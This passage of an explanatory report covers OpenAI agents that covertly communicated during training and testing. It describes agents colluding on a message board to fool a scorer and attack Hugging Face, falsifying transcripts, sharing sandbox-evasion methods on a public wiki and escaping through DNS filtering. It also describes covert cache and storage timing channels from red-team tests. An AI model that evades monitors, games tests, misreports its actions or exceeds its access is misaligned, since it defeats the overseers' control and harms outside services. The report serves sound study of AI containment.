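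The rebuild also did not change the model's weights. The model behind most of the July activity had trained while the first board existed. When OpenAI reviewed past training runs, it found rare cases in which agents had learned to use improvised channels and training had then reinforced the habit. In one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this probably made the July agents more likely to think of using a message board. Lampson's rule that a confined program keep no memory between calls is harder to meet while a model is still in training, because even if each new agent starts with an empty context, its weights retain what the model learned from earlier agents' successes. After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights.

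OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training in which agents have an official tool for working together. It often began when one agent left a note, usually for itself to use later, and another agent found the note, inferred that it was not alone, and replied. An agent that wrote the note for itself had opened a channel without meaning to communicate with another agent.

### What the July board was used for

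Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They counted about 1,200 agents on the main board between July 8 and July 13, and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents also used other boards, including one about five hours older than the main board.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some were impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents with impossible tasks worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and colleagues think these agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI puts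 more weight on their search for ready-made answers.

As in training, much of the harm came from the messages' effect on the agents that received them. OpenAI describes an agent that recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Choosing between "GO" and "HOLD" takes one bit, so the case resembles Schroeder de Witt's example of two agents that need only a signal to act. However, these agents had already exchanged thousands of messages that gave the signal its meaning. According to Wijk and colleagues, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in.

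Compared with the laboratory games, the July board is much better evidence that agents will communicate against policy when nobody has designed a task to encourage it. The agents were still under unusual pressure. They had impossible tasks, and some could reason for far longer than OpenAI's public products allow. They also ran without the instructions and safeguards that OpenAI uses for customers. In a later test, adding the customer version's software and instructions made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. That figure covers only attacks, so agents might still leave each other notes.

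The outside investigation confirms only part of this account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, which they had to analyse largely with AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The events of May were outside their scope. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, making a transcript show one command when the agent had run another. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the falsified transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

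### Posts on public wikis

Other agents stored their messages on websites that OpenAI did not control. In September, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* described about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had timed tasks that involved looking up facts. They were supposed to have read-only access to the web, but they found a way to use it to post text. From May 24, they posted on a German wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade.

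AI agents used a wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. On June 20, one agent posted a method for evading the sandbox's network limits, and 14 minutes later another claimed that the method had worked.

This was also a storage channel. Agents that are allowed to read but not write can still send information out, because a web request always sends some text to the site, and the site's owner decides what happens to that text. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, a confined agent should not have been able to call an outside website at all, because nobody had confined the website.

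Deleting the messages did not stop the agents here either. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, notes that a moderator cleaned up the wiki on June 2, but agents made about 13,000 edits in the week after June 16. When they noticed that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ" so the copies would last longer. The posts stopped abruptly on June 22, apart from a brief return on July 1 and 2.

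Some messages on the July board in the package service also contained the prefix "zz", and Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that the prefix originated on the wiki. The researchers who found the posts think the two groups of agents were probably distinct. If both claims are right, the habit passed from one group to the other. Training is one possible route, but the evidence doesn't establish it.

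In August, before the researchers published, OpenAI confirmed only the general pattern. It reported that agents encoded messages in web addresses on a shared page during training, and gave an invented example in which an agent supplies the answer to one question and asks for the answer to another. Neither OpenAI's report nor the outside investigation explicitly mentioned the wiki. The researchers linked the posts to OpenAI through what the agents wrote about themselves and through visits to the wiki from internet addresses related to the company. The visits began on June 21, the day before the posts stopped. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the Hugging Face attack, and writes that the company tried to play the matter down when challenged.

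The researchers could read the agents' posts but not their private reasoning, and they don't know whether the tasks were part of training or testing. They have good evidence of what the agents wrote and when, but weaker evidence of why they wrote it.

### The escape of September 20 and the training pause

OpenAI's repairs after July did not prevent another unprompted escape. The fullest account is *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网). On September 20, an internal research model was doing an ordinary search task, finding information about a person from clues in a blog. When its searches ran into obstacles, it contacted an outside chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses.

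As with the wiki, a service that the agent needed for reading also let it send text out. An alarm went off within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer responded about three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours before someone ended it by hand.

OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation in which its most capable models used tools, and stopped using those models inside the company. It resumed on October 1, after 11 days. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that this was the second such pause and that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had been insufficient. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also traces the pause to the September 20 escape.

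### Agents told to test containment

On October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described tests in which the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. Researchers put agents in separate virtual machines on the same physical computer, with no network connection and no writable shared files. They then told the agents to exchange secrets made up for the test.

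The agents succeeded with a timing channel through the processor's cache. One agent changed what was in the cache, and the other measured how long certain data took to read. In other tests, agents signalled through a shared storage device, competition for processor time, and a cache of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. In the storage test, the sender alternated between writing data and staying idle, and the receiver timed its own operations. One agent compared this to an acoustic modem, according to *Agent是关不住的* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

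These results are evidence that agents can do this, but they don't measure how often agents would try it unprompted. In most of the tests, the researchers told the agents which channel to use or gave them a coding scheme. In another test, the researchers gave the agents only a broad list of weaknesses, and the agents built a channel and agreed on a code themselves. Even in that test, the researchers had assigned them the task of exchanging information.

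Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* notes that security researchers had already used such channels to move data between virtual machines. The tests show that an operator can no longer assume these channels are too difficult for an agent to use, although most of them were slow. Time protection, as in seL4, would help with the caches but not with a shared storage device, so even agents on separate machines would need separate storage.

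### OpenAI's changes to containment

The largest change is that OpenAI's frontier models no longer have access to the live internet during training. They practise searching and browsing on stored copies of web pages instead. OpenAI also placed several barriers around each agent, including software containers, small virtual machines and controls on access to cloud services. It patched software, tightened network rules and adjusted its monitoring. In the tests, which used hundreds of billions of tokens, OpenAI gave the attacking agents source code, configuration details and information about known weaknesses. OpenAI will now use similar tests as part of its case that a future training run is safe enough to go ahead.

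With an offline web, agents cannot leave messages on public wikis. Agents that share the system supplying the stored pages might still signal through it, as they did through the package service, so an engineer would have to repeat the matrix analysis for that system. OpenAI also has to keep some outside connections so that its staff can run and monitor experiments, and agents might try to use those connections.

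On October 22, METR published an evaluation, carried out with Redwood Research, of OpenAI's internal monitoring as it was in July and August. It found flaws, including one that could have let hundreds of recent actions escape the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators did not check the fixes, according to Ifeng.

### Less documented claims

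Other claims about communication between agents have much less supporting evidence. In September, Emergence AI reported that agents had developed shared slang. Slang can work as a code, but it can also be a harmless way to shorten messages. Anwar and colleagues' steganographic gap could help distinguish the two. Microsoft executive Mustafa Suleyman made related remarks to Axios on December 2. Such remarks can suggest where to look, but they are weak evidence for any particular channel.

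According to a Fortune headline on September 25, OpenAI agents encoded information in nearly a million links. If so, the links would be another storage channel, but their number alone does not establish who read them or what they contained.

### Rates, capacities and channels nobody noticed

The incidents do not show how often agents communicate covertly. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluation. If that means at least 20,000, at most 6% used the main board. But this figure comes from one test with many unsolvable tasks, and participation rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed. It would be a poor estimate for agents that draft contracts or answer customers.

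Comparing companies would also be misleading. All the well-documented cases involve OpenAI, but this may partly reflect how much OpenAI and outside researchers have published about its agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. Those disclosures concern attacks and do not show whether the models had also found ways to communicate.

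The number of messages is also not enough to calculate a channel's capacity. Suppose all 70,000 items on the July board had been directory names of 100 characters, chosen freely from 64 symbols. Each name could then hold 600 bits, and the board would have carried about 42 million bits in just over five days, or roughly 90 bits per second, a little below the rate that the Orange Book classed as high. In reality, the agents wrote readable phrases, which hold far less information per character, but they also shared files, which can hold far more than a directory name. They used the board to get help, and nobody measured the maximum rate at which it could have carried data.

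The biggest gap in the incident reports is channels that nobody noticed. The first board drew a serious response only after the agents had overloaded the service, and the wiki posts survived in public logs. Both the board and the wiki posts were largely readable text. A slow timing channel between two machines would cause no outage, and network monitoring would not detect it, as Tom's Hardware notes. OpenAI's retrospective reviews searched the agents' written reasoning, so they could easily miss a signal that an agent never wrote about, or one it sent unintentionally.

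Even the public logs are incomplete. The German wiki keeps a permanent record only of edits longer than 64 characters. A 128-bit encryption key is 32 characters long in hexadecimal, so an agent could have posted one and later removed it without leaving a trace in the wiki's history.
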